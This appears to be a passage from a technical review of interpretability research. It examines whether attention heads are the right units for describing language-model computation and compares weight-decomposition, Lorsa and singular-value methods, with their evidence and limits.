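Luger and colleagues also set a demanding standard in their 2026 paper, wanting a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. The Haiku 3.5 heads that jointly predict line breaks do not qualify, because each is interpretable by itself. Luger and colleagues would also welcome a function hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active. A researcher reading top examples would be especially likely to miss such a function.

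### Splitting the weights instead of the heads

Bushnaq and colleagues look for units that need not follow the boundaries between heads. They trained a model with four layers and six heads per layer on part of the Pile, then split each of its 24 weight matrices into a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

A subcomponent measures how much of the direction $v_c$ is present in its input and outputs $u_c$ scaled by that amount. A second network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance at every token, from 0 (removable without changing the model's output) to 1 (necessary).

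The training favours subcomponents that are rarely important. It also requires the output to stay almost the same when any combination of the unimportant ones is wholly or partly removed. The researchers test this with random combinations and with combinations that an optimiser selects to change the output as much as possible. Otherwise the method could create a separate subcomponent for every text that reproduced the right output without being part of the model's real computation.

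Subcomponents can cross heads because of how a layer stores its weights. The query matrix for the whole layer has 768 rows, 128 for each head. Each $u_c$ therefore has six slices, and nothing forces five of them to be zero. Leaving aside scaling, the attention score in head $h$ is

$$s^{(h)}_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,\big(u_c^{(h)} \cdot R\, u_{c'}^{(h)}\big)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

where $c$ is a query subcomponent, $c'$ is a key subcomponent, and $R$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The outer factors, which depend on the text, are the same for every head. Only the middle factor differs, so a pair of subcomponents can have the same trigger throughout the layer but affect some heads more than others.

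None of the 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use in layer 1 (the second layer) was confined to one head. Bushnaq and colleagues call this only indirect evidence that heads share computation, so they examined three behaviours in more detail.

| Behaviour | Subcomponents | Heads involved | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending to the previous token | q:316 with k:329 | Five of six, most strongly 1.1 | Removing q:316 |
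| Attending to the previous syntactic boundary | q:316 with k:119 | Almost all, at different distances | Strength of the pair in the weights and in texts |
| Attending from "is" to "it" or "there" | q:308 with k:218 and k:485 | Mainly 1.3, with some in 1.5 | Causal importance and strength of the pairs |

Both previous-token subcomponents are important on more than 96 per cent of tokens. Removing q:316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent made no distinguishable difference. This is good evidence that one part of the weights controls the same behaviour in several heads. The heads seem to use this behaviour to move different information, but the measurements of what they read and write support this only weakly.

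The boundary behaviour combines the same query subcomponent with a key subcomponent that is active on punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some words such as "the" and "and". Head 1.4 seems to attend to boundaries many tokens back, while heads 1.0 and 1.5 attend to nearer ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that this could help the model close brackets or continue a list, but they did not trace how later layers use the information.

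### "It is" and "there is"

The third behaviour is a response to particular words. Query subcomponent q:308 activates strongly on many linking verbs, such as "is", "was", "seems" and "remains", but it is usually causally important only when "it", "there", "here" or a related word comes before the verb. For example, it is important in "it was announced that" and "There is a theorem", but usually not in "he was excited".

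The keys explain this, because q:308 has two strong matches among the key subcomponents in the layer. Subcomponent k:218 is active on "it", and k:485 is most active on "there" but also responds to "here" and "it". The high query activation on "was" in "he was excited" therefore has no effect, because "he" does not provide a matching key. A list of texts with high query activation would thus give a misleading description.

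Bushnaq and colleagues describe the behaviour as detecting existential and expletive constructions. In an existential construction, "there" introduces something that exists, as in "there is a problem". An expletive "it" refers to nothing, as in "it is raining". The subcomponents are less precise than this description. The pair with k:218 also responds to "It is mine", where "it" refers to a real object. The pair can also make a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. A better description of that pair is "a linking verb somewhere after 'it'".

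The two pairs overlap but are not duplicates. In a text containing "make it probable", the pair with k:218 detects "it" but the pair with k:485 does not. Both pairs tend to occur with the same value subcomponents, which carry information about both grammar and content. One value subcomponent, v:448, seems to accompany k:485 but not k:218. This might help later layers distinguish "there is" from "it is", but the researchers leave the downstream effects to future work.

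No removal experiment like the one for q:316 supports this account. The causal importance values are indirect evidence, since a network learned to estimate them from the effects of removing subcomponents. A more convincing test would be to remove q:308 and check whether the model's predictions change after "it is" and "there is" but not after "he is". Bushnaq and colleagues did test one attention subcomponent in layer 3 this way. Removing it changed the model's top prediction after "The princess lost" from "her" to "his".

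The evidence that this behaviour is spread over several heads is also weaker than for the other two. Both pairs act mostly in head 1.3, with a small contribution from 1.5 and almost none elsewhere. A description that assigned the response to head 1.3 would lose little, provided it allowed for the head's other functions. The previous-token behaviour does not meet the standard set by Luger and colleagues either, because attention to recent tokens is easy to see in a single head.

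The decomposition is only approximate. Using only the subcomponents marked as important raises the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, about the level the model had reached after 8 to 12 per cent of its training computation. Some of the subcomponents marked as unimportant also matter in combination. A short search for harmful combinations of them changed the output moderately, and a search eight times as long changed it drastically.

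### Thousands of smaller heads

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a wider replacement layer. Its method, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), replaces the 12 heads in a layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small units trained to reproduce the original layer's output. Each unit writes along only one direction, and at most 64 are active at any token. The units share query and key weights in groups of 64 to save parameters.

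Many of the resulting descriptions come closer to naming a phrase than most labels for whole heads do. One unit is active when the previous token is "can" or "could", and a second is active on "the other" and "another". Other units respond to years of birth and death, and to "public static" in Java code. A unit that predicts "you" by induction attends to earlier places where "you" followed the current word, such as "thank". Original heads 5.0 and 5.7 contribute almost equally to this unit.

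He and colleagues estimate that about 25 per cent of the units are spread over several original heads. This supports the idea that heads share functions, but the "you" unit is not the missing example of superposition, because heads 5.0 and 5.7 are both recognisable induction heads. The units also belong to a replacement trained to imitate the original layer, and the replacement may produce the same output in a different way.

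In 24 comparisons of automatic description scores, the Lorsa units did better than SAE features in six, worse in three and about the same in the rest. Luger and colleagues object that giving each unit only one output direction splits broad behaviours into many pieces. The published examples support this. Separate units perform induction for "ve", for last names and for abbreviations, and three units in layer 6 have the same description, "Abbreviations in parentheses". A researcher would have to put these pieces back together to learn what an induction head does.

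### Components inside known heads

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tie each piece of a weight matrix to a feature of the model's activations. They also train the pieces to reproduce that matrix's output, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues rely on the model's final output.

The methods were compared by showing a language model four examples from one weight component and one from another, and asking it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20.

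| Matrix | Method of Cao and colleagues | Method of Bushnaq and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MLP input, GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| MLP output, Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Attention output, Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 |

The older method did no better than chance on the two larger models, so its results for a four-layer model may not carry over. But the comparison covers only one matrix from each of three models, and none is a query or key matrix, the kinds on which Bushnaq and colleagues based their claims about attention patterns.

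Cao and colleagues then decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and examined heads that Wang and colleagues had identified using the sentences about Mary and John. In the induction head 5.5, they found a query component active on names and a key component active on tokens following names. Removing this pair suppressed the head's induction attention. Removing a pair from head 8.6, which helps to stop later heads from copying the repeated name, substantially weakened that head's characteristic attention pattern.

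These results add detail to the accounts of known heads without replacing them. "Head 5.5 performs induction" becomes "this pair within head 5.5 performs induction on names". The new description also has limits, since the researchers found a general component for tokens after a name but none specific to tokens after "John". They also started with heads that had already been named, so the analysis was more likely to find functions within those heads than functions spread across several.

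### An objection to naming heads

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, object to the growing list of named head types, which they call "excessively crude". Researchers usually choose a task, find the heads that matter for it and name them after it. The names do not show how heads are related, and giving a head one name hides its other functions.

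Their alternative starts from the weights, splitting each head's QK circuit into pairs of directions by singular value decomposition, as Franco and colleagues did, and then splitting its OV circuit in the same way. A language model then describes the three strongest directions of each kind for all 512 heads of Llama 3.2-1B. In head 11.25, one query direction responds to words about festivals, and its matching key direction responds to months, holidays and seasonal events. The head attends from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween", and setting the strength of this pair of directions to zero disrupted that attention. Other directions in the same head relate to location, so "the Halloween head" would be an incomplete name.

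Cho and colleagues also place each head in a continuous space according to its strongest query and key directions. As expected, nearby heads tend to have similar attention patterns, but the researchers describe the correlation as slight, so a head's position does not yet help much in predicting what it will attend to.

Cho and colleagues do not treat high scores as proof that a direction is meaningful, because automatic methods can produce plausible, high-scoring descriptions even for random directions. Many of their own directions scored zero. They also acknowledge that a single direction may mix several meanings, or that one meaning may need several directions. Their method analyses each head's weights separately, so it gives a polysemantic head several descriptions but does not help with a function that several heads share.

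### Reasons to keep describing heads

The model's design fixes its heads, so two researchers who study head 9.9 of GPT-2 small are studying the same weights. Learned units depend on the training method and often on the number of units allowed. Bushnaq and colleagues partly address this problem, since the number of subcomponents their method used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when they allowed eight times as many. But a stable count does not make the subcomponents as easy for other researchers to identify as a numbered head.

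Heads also matter to the computation because each head applies softmax separately. The same pair of subcomponents can produce strong attention in one head and little in another, where other tokens have higher scores. An explanation of where attention goes therefore has to refer to heads, even if the weights that determine the scores span several of them.

How well heads work as units may depend on the model. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) looked for heads that attend to the word that settles the meaning of an ambiguous one. In Pythia-14M, head 3.2 gave that word an average of 0.76 of its attention, about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean for all heads. Pythia-410M had more candidates, in various layers. These heads may perform similar functions separately or one function together, and average attention cannot show which.

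Luger and colleagues treat heads as stand-ins for better units that nobody can yet extract reliably. They expect those units to look much like heads, and some may be just as complicated. The answer selection head in Haiku 3.5, for example, may have a single function that needs many directions at once.
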